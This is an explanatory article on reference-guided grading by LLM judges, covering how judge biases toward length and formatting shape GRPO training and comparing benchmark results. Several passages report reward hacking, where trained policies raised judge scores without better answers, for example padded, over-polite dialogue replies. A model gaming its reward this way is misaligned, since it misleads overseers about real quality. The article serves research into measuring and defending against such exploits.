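# Reference-guided grading as a defense against rewards for surface features

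## LLM judges, surface features and reference answers

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers. Developers use one when no program can check the answer, as with an essay, health advice or a reply in a conversation. They use the scores to rank finished models or to train new ones. A judge's weaknesses do more damage in training, because training moves a model toward whatever raises its score. If a judge gives more points to a long, tidy answer than to a plain one with the same content, a model trained on those points will write long, tidy answers.

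Reference-guided grading is one defense developers have tried against rewards for surface features. The judge receives the answer to be scored and a reference answer that serves as a standard, and should then compare the two on content. A person or a model may write the reference. An expert solution is a long worked reference by a specialist. In reference-free grading, the judge receives only the task and one or more answers to it.

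### From a score to a training signal

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and many of them train it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each round, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge scores each answer, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simple form of this rule and defines the advantage of answer i as A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G), where r_i is the answer's score and G is the size of the group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.55. The last answer then has an advantage of +0.25, so training makes it more likely and the other three less likely.

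Only score differences within the group affect training. When every answer gets the same score, the group provides no training signal, and the Olmo developers discard such groups. A small bias in the judge therefore matters more than its size suggests. If four answers have identical content but the judge adds a tenth of a point to one of them for its headings and bold type, that formatting provides the entire training signal for that prompt.

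In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer alone, say from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 10. Where answers are simply right or wrong, it accepts or rejects them, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers it accepts. In pairwise grading, the judge picks the better of two answers or, in some setups, declares a tie. These verdicts must then be converted into a reward. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares the answers to a prompt two at a time and uses each answer's share of wins as its score. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers; for example, 16 answers make 120 pairs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) criticized pairwise grading for this growth and pointwise grading because it can miss subtle differences between two answers.

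A judge may also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry weights. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the true criteria divided by the total of the positive weights. If the weights are 3, 2 and −1, where the −1 is a penalty for, say, an invented source, an answer that meets only the first criterion and triggers the penalty gets (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. A rubric lists what a good answer has to do, whereas a reference is an example of a good answer. This difference matters most on tasks with many good answers, such as writing a short story, because a reference shows only one of them.

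### Surface features and reward hacking

A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as length, formatting or tone, that can change while the content stays the same. Style-driven scoring is the part of a judge's score that changes when only surface features change. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as unbiased if a rewrite T that preserves an answer's facts and logic leaves its average score unchanged, E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], and counts any significant gap as bias. The paper tests seven kinds of cue, including a few extra transitional phrases, more scholarly wording, a "GPT-4:" label in front of the answer, a statement that the text had undergone careful revision, and a plausible academic citation. The citation may not be a surface feature, because a reader who looks it up will treat it as content, and an invented one as an error.

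An early test by Zheng and colleagues separated length from content. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original, so that five items became ten with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still good. Outside such tests, a longer answer often does contain more, so a judge that gives it more points may be right.

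Reward hacking means that a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality in ordinary training, so they built a setting with a known bias. One judge scored the answers normally. A second checked for a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it was present. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the normal judge's score fell or stalled. This divergence began between steps 68 and 478 of training, depending on the run.

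The damage showed up on outside tests too. A policy trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of health advice. With the normal judge alone, it reached 47.4. The bonus was artificial, and the "clean" score came from another LLM judge with its own biases, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how strong natural biases are.

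### A case from dialogue training

Natural biases were enough in an experiment by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge, another copy of the same model, gave each candidate two scores between 0 and 1, one for similarity in meaning to the person's real reply and one for completeness, meaning whether it contained all the relevant information in that reply. The reward was the sum of the two scores.

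Training raised the average reward from the judge to about 1.4, and to about 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying. But the model got worse at predicting what real people said. The average log-probability it assigned to real human replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Two annotators also chose blind between a model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations. They chose the model's reply in 36.5% of comparisons before training, and in none for the policies trained on the judge's scores.

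The policies' replies had turned into implausibly long, polite monologues. They restated details of the conversation, affirmed things unnecessarily, asked superfluous questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a length-based reward, but new exploits appeared.

The absence of a reference cannot explain this, because the grading was reference-guided and the judge saw the real human reply every time. The criteria may have contributed, since completeness rewards a reply for covering everything in the reference and doesn't penalize what the reply adds. The judge was also small. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the team did not use for training because of its cost and rate limits. The small judge's scores on the two criteria had correlated above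 0.5 with those of Opus on 100 samples. That was a reasonable check, but agreement on ordinary replies is weak evidence of agreement on the odd ones a policy produces after hundreds of training steps spent optimizing for the judge's score.

### How researchers measure the effect of style

Most measurements use fixed pairs of answers, one better than the other, and count how often the judge prefers the better one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts from chat, safety, mathematics and coding, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings, bullets and bold type. The benchmark compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

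| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy measures how well a judge tells right from wrong when the style is equal. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, so the drop from normal to hard accuracy measures how much style drives the scores. In one example, a reward model, a type of LLM judge that outputs a number directly, gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation about Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The reward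 model with the best overall average in 2024 was 46.6% accurate on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

RM-Bench does not keep content fully constant across its style variants. The concise versions are summaries, and in the chat portion a concise right answer averages 40 tokens (word pieces), compared with 406 for a detailed wrong one. A judge that picks the longer text there may be giving credit for true material that the summary dropped. The comparison between plain text and Markdown isolates formatting better, because GPT-4o was instructed to remove the formatting without changing the content.

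*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the researchers tried to make the failing answer look better. For the largest group of these, they searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original but different in substance. A weak model answered the original instruction. The failing answer was a response to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model, so it was fluent but answered the wrong question. Four judges built on ChatGPT then voted on each pair in both orders. The researchers dropped the pairs that most of the eight votes got right and checked the rest by hand.

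That filter makes the adversarial part of LLMBar hard by design, so accuracy on it is useful for comparing judges but isn't a good measure of how often polish misleads a judge in ordinary use. Not every error comes from style, since a judge can also overlook that an answer addresses a different question. LLMBar can't separate these two causes because it has no versions of the same pairs in matching styles.

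Alongside these accuracies, researchers often report how often a judge's verdict changes when it sees the same two answers in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 consistent on only 65.0% of pairs of similar answers. The problem has shrunk but not gone away. For the judges that *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) singles out, swapping the answers changes between 7.7% and 38.6% of verdicts.

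A judge that changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped is unreliable on that pair, but the change is an effect of order, not style. The policy cannot learn to exploit order, because order is part of the judge's prompt and not the answer, and developers can largely cancel the effect by running both orders. A consistent verdict does not rule out a style bias, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass the swap test perfectly. Zeng and colleagues found that their most consistent GPT-4 prompt gave the same verdict in both orders on 96.8% of the adversarial pairs, but was right on 80.3%.

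### References before and after LLM judges

Automatic metrics used reference texts before LLM judges existed. BLEU (2002), for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), for summaries, score a text by the words and word sequences it shares with references. These counts are fast and repeatable, but they depend on wording. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that such metrics perform poorly on tasks such as story generation, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. Zheng and colleagues had already made the same objection for open-ended chat, and added that most such questions had no reference answer. Their GPT-4 judge, which usually worked without a reference, agreed with human experts on 85% of votes that were not ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Results like this made reference-free grading common. Zheng and colleagues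 kept reference-guided grading for mathematics and reasoning questions, where the judge first wrote its own reference answer.

References have since returned in the training of large models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that checks free-form answers against a known correct answer where one exists, and scores creative writing from the question and the answer alone. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a reward in which an older Qwen model scores each response against a reference, and another that uses no reference and so covers a broader range of requests. It gives a reason for the reference that is unrelated to style, which is that fixed rules reject good answers in an unexpected format, while a judge with a reference does not need a set format. *Olmo 3* makes the same division for chat, with one judge prompt that includes a reference answer and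 one that does not. In both cases, the judge scores the quality of the response between 0 and 1. Some of the references came from existing training examples, which the developers had GPT-4.1 rewrite for clarity.

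## How a reference answer is used, and why it should help

Developers give a judge a reference so that it scores content instead of style. The argument that this protects training has five premises:

1. Judges lean on style when they cannot assess content.
2. A reference supplies the content that the judge lacks.
3. The judge uses the reference when it scores.
4. Training does not lead the policy to a new gap between the score and the quality of the answer.
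5. A good reference exists for the question.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a reference reduces the effect of style on scores for a fixed set of answers. Premise 4 extends the claim to training, and premise 5 restricts it to questions that have a good reference.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 is that judges fall back on style when they cannot tell whether an answer is right, because they must still give a score and length, layout and tone are easy to see. If this fully explains why judges reward style, a judge that recognizes an error should mark the answer down however polished it is. The premise fails to the extent that judges notice a problem in the content and choose the polished answer anyway.

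*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long research reports, describes a judge that flagged a report's citations as possibly fictional but still preferred the report because it treated precise numbers as evidence. In another case, a judge with no knowledge of the film *Ne Zha 2* called a real record fabricated, and in a third, a judge mistook tidy organization for depth. These cases show gaps in knowledge alongside surface biases, but they don't establish that the gaps cause the biases.

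The words "cannot assess" are also too narrow, because a judge can misgrade a question it is able to answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when it had only the question. When it compared two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 and declared the second one correct. Both answers were single sentences, so style can't explain the error. GPT-4 followed an answer it had just read. This weakens premise 1 as stated but helps the case for references, because even a capable judge may do better with the right answer in front of it.

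Premise 2 is easier to test. Researchers can give a judge the same pairs of answers with and without a reference and check whether its accuracy still drops when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. If the drop is unchanged, the reference has not supplied what was missing. Subramanian ran this comparison on RM-Bench with a small judge. Without a reference, the drop was large even though the prompt told the judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. The drop disappeared when the judge was asked whether the final answer matched a reference. A stricter test would give the judge a reference written for a different question. If that helped as much, the benefit would come from the prompt's wording rather than the reference's content.

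Premise 3 is hard to test when the reference agrees with what the judge already believes, because a correct verdict doesn't show whether the judge used the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, therefore swapped the correct reference for a wrong one. They then had the judge grade one answer that agreed with the swapped reference and one that agreed with the original. A judge that follows its reference would accept the first and reject the second. Many of the 13 judges often failed to do this, and tended to reject answers that matched the reference they had been given. This is direct evidence against premise 3 when the reference conflicts with the judge's beliefs, which is also when a reference could help most.

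A training run would refute premise 4 if the judge had a good reference and its scores rose while an independent measure of quality stalled or fell. This happened in the dialogue experiment of Gandhi and colleagues, at least for a small judge with criteria that rewarded completeness. Measuring a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is not enough to test this premise. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against two judges that compared answers with a reference, and the policies exploited the more accurate judge more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, points out that a judge's error does no harm in training if the policy never produces the kind of answer that triggers it.

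Whether premise 5 holds can depend on the question. It fails completely if competent experts write references that contradict each other and nobody can tell which is right. More often it fails in part, because a sound reference leaves out something important or is only one of many good answers. Subramanian found that a reference helped only where a single correct answer existed.

### An illustration with two weights

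A small model with invented numbers makes the argument more precise. Suppose a judge's score is

score = a × content + b × style,

where content and style each run from 0 to 1. The weight a is how strongly the score responds to the real quality of the content, and b is how strongly it responds to style. Premise 1 then says that a is low when the judge has no reference, and premises 2 and 3 say that a reference raises it.

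Suppose a plain correct answer has content 1 and style 0.2, and a polished wrong answer has content 0.2 and style 0.8. The correct answer is ahead by 0.8 on content and behind by 0.6 on style, so it wins if 0.8a is greater than 0.6b, that is, if a/b is above 0.75. A subtler wrong answer, with one bad detail, might have content 0.8 and the same style. The correct answer is then ahead by only 0.2 on content, so it wins only if a/b is above 3.

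| Illustrative case | a | b | Plain correct answer | Polished wrong answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, large error | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | wrong |
| Reference that the judge uses, large error | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | correct |
| Reference that the judge mostly ignores, large error | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | wrong |
| Reference that the judge uses, subtle error | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 | wrong |
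| Same, and the judge also cares less about style | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.56 | correct |

The ranking flips in the second row although the judge's weight on style is unchanged. In the third row, the reference changes *a* too little to flip the ranking. In the fourth, *a* is twice its value in the first row, but the two answers are so close in content that polish still determines the ranking. Such pairs are common late in training, when a policy's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

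Now suppose both answers are correct and differ only in style. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the plain one gets 0.70 and the polished one gets 1.00. The gap of 0.30 is b times the difference in style and doesn't depend on a. If these two answers form a group in GRPO, the entire training signal comes from style, however large a is. A reference can therefore correct a judge's rankings of right and wrong answers without removing the policy's reward for adding headings.

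Real judges might not add content and style in this way. The model is still useful for comparing forms of reference-guided grading, because b can be larger under some forms than others.

### Does the final answer agree with the reference?

The narrowest form of reference-guided grading checks only whether a response agrees with the reference. In the version Subramanian used, GPT-5.6 first solves the user's request and writes either the final answer or a summary of the solution in one to three sentences. The judge then receives the request, the reference and a single response, with a prompt that describes the reference as a trusted solution. It returns the probability that this statement is true: "The final answer in response agrees with reference_answer." To compare two responses, the researcher grades each one separately and picks the one with the higher probability.

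Asking a judge only whether a response's final answer matches the reference leaves little room for style to affect the grade. The judge can still misread a response or be misled by a confident claim in it, but it isn't asked which response is more helpful or better presented. The drawback is that the grade ignores most of the response. A clear explanation, a muddled one and a faulty argument all get the same score if they reach the same answer. This form of grading suits mathematics and factual questions, but has no obvious meaning for a request such as a wedding speech.

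Reference-guided grading is also cheap when many responses share a prompt, as in GRPO, because they can share one reference. In a test with 16 responses per prompt, one reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 calls to a fast judge called Jev cost $0.0051. Using GPT-5.6 with reasoning to grade all 16 cost $0.0827, about 16 times as much.

### Which answer is better, with the reference as context?

In pairwise grading, the judge can see the reference beside both answers. In their 2023 prompt for MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to compare each answer with the reference, identify and correct mistakes, and then name a winner or a tie. They also wrote a pointwise version, in which the judge finishes by giving a score from 1 to 10.

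In their experiment, the judge, GPT-4, wrote the reference itself. It first answered the question without seeing any other answers. A second prompt then gave it that answer as the reference, together with the two answers to be compared. They used two prompts because a simpler method had worked less well. That method used a single prompt containing both answers and an instruction to solve the problem independently before grading.

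In one of their examples, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and the correct count is 19. One answer said so in a single sentence. The other worked through two cases and correctly found the integers from −14 to 4, but miscounted them as 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it copied the long solution, including the mistake, and judged the short answer wrong. When asked the question separately, it got 19. GPT-4 may have erred because only the long answer contained a derivation to copy, rather than because it favored style over content.

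The researchers compared the three prompts on ten mathematics questions. For each question, GPT-4 judged answers from two weak models in both orders, giving 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, in the same prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Reference that the judge wrote beforehand | 3 of 20 |

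These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes that current models rarely make. The sample is also tiny. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be. The prompts also differed in more than the reference. The default prompt's criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, while the other two prompts mentioned only correctness and helpfulness. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the request for detail.

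A reference written by the judge can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. It can only keep the answers being graded from swaying the judge on questions the judge can already answer correctly. If the judge would get a question wrong on its own, the method gives it a wrong reference and a reason to trust that reference.

With a simple prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with one from a stronger model barely helps, though we would then expect a large gain. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges, using a prompt from the LLMBar researchers. The judges' average agreement with human choices was 73.3% with references they wrote themselves and 74.0% with references from GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues attributed the small gain to the prompt, which included a reference but gave little guidance on how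 to use it.

Another older prompt they tested, from the HREF benchmark, tells the judge to consult a human-written reference when checking whether an answer follows the instruction, sounds natural and gets its facts right. It then asks which answer the judge prefers on aesthetic grounds, a question that doesn't use the reference. This prompt may raise the weight a, but its aesthetic question explicitly encourages b.

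### RefEval and RefMatch

Shi and colleagues wrote two pairwise prompts that make the reference more central. In both, the judge sees the instruction, the reference and two outputs, and must reply with only the name of the winner. On average, the 11 judges picked the human-preferred answer more often with either of these prompts than with the older ones.

RefEval has the judge decide which output better follows the instruction, as usual, but provides the reference as an example of success. It describes the reference as "effective and factually correct" and has the judge check the facts in each output against it. The judge should also work out how the reference delivers a helpful, accurate and natural response, then compare how closely each output matches the reference. One rule discourages extraneous content beyond the reference, and another favors brief outputs with no verbose explanation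 unless the instruction calls for one.

With RefMatch, the judge chooses the output that shows "closer similarity to the reference" rather than the one it considers better. The prompt describes the reference as the ground truth. Before comparing the outputs, the judge must identify which aspects of the reference are essential, given the instruction. An output doesn't match if it adds information beyond the reference, has the wrong number of items, or shares the reference's words or format but fails to do what the instruction requires.

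| | RefEval | RefMatch |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | which output follows the instruction better | which output is more similar to the reference |
| Role of the reference | example of success and check on facts | target |
| Content beyond the reference | discouraged | discouraged |
| General rule in favor of brevity | yes | no |
| Similar wording or format | not mentioned | ignored if the output fails the instruction |

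Each prompt can replace the judge's old preference for polish with a new preference for some other surface feature. With RefEval, the likely one is length. The rules on brevity and extraneous content are a sensible response to judges that favor long outputs, and they will penalize padding, but they may also penalize useful material. Suppose the instruction is to explain why bread goes stale, and the reference does it in three sentences. If an output explains it equally well and adds a correct tip on storage, the judge has grounds to mark it down for the addition. The reference-free prompt that Shi and colleagues used for comparison also contains the brevity rule, so that rule's effect doesn't come from the reference. The rule on extraneous content does depend on the reference, and the shorter the reference is, the more the rule pushes outputs to be short.

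RefMatch may reward an output for resembling the reference in style. Shi and colleagues describe its judge as "a semantic and stylistic matcher". The prompt does not explicitly ask for similar style, and it rules out surface matches for outputs that fail the instruction. But when both outputs satisfy the instruction, the judge can still prefer the one that shares the reference's headings, tone or layout. In the two-weight model, b would then be the weight on resemblance to the reference's style instead of on polish in general. This favors the plain answer if the reference is plain, but still favors the polished one if the reference is a chatbot's answer full of bullets and bold type. In their main tests of judges, Shi and colleagues used references from GPT-4o.

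Copying a reference's style is a milder problem than unlimited padding, because once a policy matches that style, exaggerating it earns no more reward. A developer can also choose the style by choosing the references. But if a judge rewards answers for matching the reference's style, it is still scoring style, and a test that only checks whether the judge has stopped favoring long answers would miss this.

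Shi and colleagues also tried prompts with three references. In one, the judge looks for overall similarity to the whole set, and in another, for the best match between an output and any single reference. The second seems better suited to tasks with many good answers, since a good short story need not resemble the average of three others. Another method runs a separate comparison for each reference and takes a majority vote.

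### How good is the answer on a scale, beside the reference?

A pointwise judge can score an answer on a scale while looking at the reference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this form, which it calls Reference-Likert, as a baseline for training on medical and scientific questions. The prompt describes the reference as a high-quality answer that should serve as a benchmark. The judge rates the new answer's overall quality from 1 to 10 compared with the reference, considering factors such as accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness. The reward is this rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

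This form is easy to apply to almost any question, and it produces a reward directly, without comparing pairs. It also leaves more to the judge than asking whether an answer agrees with the reference. "Overall quality" can include presentation, and the prompt doesn't specify how much completeness should count relative to accuracy. It also doesn't specify what score an answer should get for matching the reference. If a match earns a 10, an answer that improves on the reference can't score higher, but if a match earns an 8, the judge has no guidance on what deserves the other two points and may award them for surface features.

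The reference-free baseline in the same work, called Direct-Likert, asks for a rating of overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) and names no factors. The reference-guided version therefore gives the grader a more specific prompt as well as a reference. Any difference between policies trained with the two versions is an upper limit on what the reference contributed only if the list of factors did no harm, which seems likely but is untested.

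### Does the answer meet criteria drawn from the reference?

The reference can also be used before grading starts. In Gunjal and colleagues' main method, a language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and assigns it a weight. The judge later sees the criteria and the answer being graded, but not the reference. Strictly speaking, this is rubric grading, not reference-guided grading, but the content of the reference still reaches the judge through the criteria.

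One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. The reference calculates the full requirement as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric assigns 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial. An answer that recommends the full 780 misses the second criterion, however fluent and well organized it is. The judge can see this without medical knowledge because the criterion includes the number.

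The criteria depend on more than the reference, however. For one chemistry question, the reference was a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The others, on topics such as polarity, solubility constants and the effect of emulsifiers, come from the question and the rubric-writing model's background knowledge. The reference answer would score badly on its own rubric, because the one criterion it meets is worth 5 points and the positive weights add up to 24.

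The criteria can also reward style. The instructions for writing the rubrics list style among the things a criterion may cover, and define optional criteria as helpful style or extra depth. The chemistry rubric gives 2 points for "enhanced detail", such as additional examples, compared with 5 for an essential fact. Those 2 points still matter when every answer in a group has the essential facts right. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested rubrics on RM-Bench, always using the concise version of the right answer. Accuracy generally fell when the wrong answer was longer or had Markdown formatting, most sharply on chat and safety questions.

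## How much style-driven scoring falls on fixed sets of answers

If premises 1 and 2 hold, a judge with a reference should be less likely to prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one. Subramanian measured this most directly, on a sample of 150 RM-Bench prompts with nine style pairings each. No policy had trained against these judges, so the results don't bear on premise 4.

Most of the judges were decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for the answers to fixed questions, such as a yes-or-no question or a choice between two responses, without writing any text. They are fast and cheap but cannot work through a problem before they answer. Kev-4B is a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and Perplexity's pplx-decider has 27 billion. Jev is a closed commercial model from TypeSafe.

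### Polished wrong answers against plain right ones

Subramanian measures style bias by taking a judge's accuracy when the wrong answer is more elaborate and subtracting its accuracy when the right answer is more elaborate. A judge unaffected by style has a gap of zero. The gap is usually larger than the drop from normal to hard accuracy because it also includes the accuracy a judge gains when the right answer is more elaborate.

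| Judge and method | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, pairwise | 61.6% | 80.9% | 87.6% | −26.0 |
| Kev-4B, pointwise score from 1 to 6 | 62.7% | 70.4% | 74.9% | −12.2 |
| Kev-4B, checklist | 68.2% | 81.6% | 88.0% | −19.8 |
| Kev-4B, reference | 83.6% | 83.9% | 81.6% | +1.9 |
| Jev, pairwise | 75.8% | 87.1% | 88.7% | −12.9 |
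| Jev, reference | 89.6% | 90.1% | 89.7% | −0.1 |
| pplx-decider, pairwise | 68.7% | 84.9% | 92.0% | −23.3 |
| pplx-decider, checklist | 82.7% | 91.3% | 92.2% | −9.6 |

With a reference, Kev-4B became 22 points more accurate on the pairs where polish favored the wrong answer. It became 6 points less accurate where polish favored the right answer, presumably because polish had caused some of its earlier successes there. Its average accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 83.0%, so reporting only the average would hide most of the change.

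The reference explains only part of the reduction in the gap. The pairwise runs compared two responses side by side, while the runs with a reference graded each response separately and asked a narrower question, whether it agreed with the reference. Separate grading shrinks the gap even without a reference. When Kev-4B scored each response from 1 to 6, the gap was 12.2 points, although overall accuracy was also lower. When it answered a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions on each response, the gap was 19.8 points. Separate grading might therefore account for 6 to 14 of the original 26 points, and the reference and the narrower question for the rest. A cleaner control would ask the judge, without a reference, only whether the final answer is correct. The checklist includes a similar question, but Subramanian reports only the combined result.

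Separate grading also helped on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written pairs targeting six kinds of bias. On the length pairs, Kev-4B was right 47% of the time in pairwise grading and 94% with the checklist, again without a reference. A developer who finds length bias in a small pairwise judge should probably try separate grading with a checklist first, since it needs no references.

The starting gaps may be somewhat too large. Subramanian ran four of the decision models on all 11,943 pairs in RM-Bench, using pairwise grading. The gap was 9.1 points for Jev and 17.0 for pplx-decider. The runs with a reference used only the sample. Any error in the starting gaps matters less for the main result, because both judges' gaps were within two points of zero with a reference.

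A judge can have a gap of zero and still give credit for style. In the two-weight model, the gap closes if b, the weight on style, falls to zero or if a, the weight on content, grows large enough. The agreement question probably lowers b, since it doesn't mention presentation, but RM-Bench can't confirm this because it has no pairs of equally good answers in different styles.

### When the judge lacks the answer

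JudgeBench is a good test of whether a reference supplies missing content, though it has no style variants. Each of the 350 pairs in Subramanian's sample contains a right and a wrong answer to a hard question in mathematics, reasoning, programming or an academic subject. A reference raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 66.6% to 88.0% and Jev's from 82.3% to 91.4%. With a reference, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1% without a reference.

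The smaller judges approached GPT-5.6's accuracy because they only had to compare each response with a reference answer that GPT-5.6 had written. For the same reason, they would also repeat GPT-5.6's mistakes.

Kev-4B seems to have lacked the chance to work the problem out. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size built on the same base, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to give a verdict at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. With a reference, that reasoning happens in advance, once per prompt. Programming remained Kev-4B's weakest subject even with a reference, at 79%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 98% without one. A short summary of the solution often isn't enough to tell whether a particular program runs.

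The largest improvement came on graduate-level science questions, where the judge had to find a correct response among 16 samples. Kev-4B succeeded on 45.0% of the questions with the checklist, barely more than the 40.8% expected from a random pick, and on 83.3% with a reference. That difference is too large to be noise, even with only 60 questions in this group.

Length had little to do with this improvement. Across the whole benchmark, the correlation between Kev-4B's scores and the length of the responses to a prompt was 0.01 with both the checklist and the reference, so there was no length bias to remove. RM-Bench is designed to set polish against correctness, and a judge with a large gap there may show no preference for polish among ordinary samples. Subramanian did not report the same correlation for formatting or tone, so those could still have mattered.

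### When agreement is the wrong question

On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, a reference lowered accuracy for the four most accurate models and raised it for the other ten, some by less than a point. DReX-Max, the most accurate decision model without a reference, fell from 87.0% to 81.8% with one, and d1-ultra fell from 86.7% to 79.1%. Comparing the reference with the checklist is fairer because both grade each response separately, and the checklist was more accurate than the reference for eleven of the 14 models.

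Subramanian's explanation is that many RewardBench 2 items have no single checkable answer. The results for Kev-4B by category support this.

| RewardBench 2 category | Pick one of four | Checklist | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 47% | 62% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 73% | 80% |
| Safety | 57% | 78% | 95% |
| Focus | 93% | 92% | 70% |
| Precise instruction following | 45% | 50% | 28% |

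A random pick would be right 25% of the time, so the reference left Kev-4B with almost no ability to pick the right response on precise instructions. Suppose a user asks for a product description of exactly 50 words. An 80-word response can agree with the reference about the product, and the agreement question doesn't cover word count. Likewise, a response that goes off topic may still reach the same final answer. The gain on safety is more surprising, because a harmful request has no answer in the usual sense. One likely reason is that the reference declines the request, and a small judge can easily see whether a response declines too.

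These categories suggest why references made the best judges less accurate and the weak ones more accurate. A strong judge already catches most errors of fact and arithmetic, so a reference adds little there, but the judge can still lose accuracy on focus and instructions. Subramanian gives the breakdown only for Kev-4B, so this remains an inference. If it is correct, the loss comes from asking judges whether a response agrees with the reference on prompts where agreement isn't what makes a response good. A developer could avoid much of this loss by sorting the prompts and using references only for those with a definite answer.

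### The reference or the instructions

Shi and colleagues used pairwise grading throughout and changed the prompt, so their results exclude the effect of grading each answer separately. They tested 11 open judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, comparing their verdicts with human ones on 1,385 pairs from five datasets, including both parts of LLMBar.

| Prompt | Reference | LLMBar-Adversarial | Average of five datasets |
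|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LLMBar prompt | none | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| LLMBar prompt for references | written by the judge | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| LLMBar prompt for references | written by GPT-4o | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| PRePair | none | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | none | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | written by GPT-4o | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| RefEval | written by GPT-4o | 74.9% | 79.1% |

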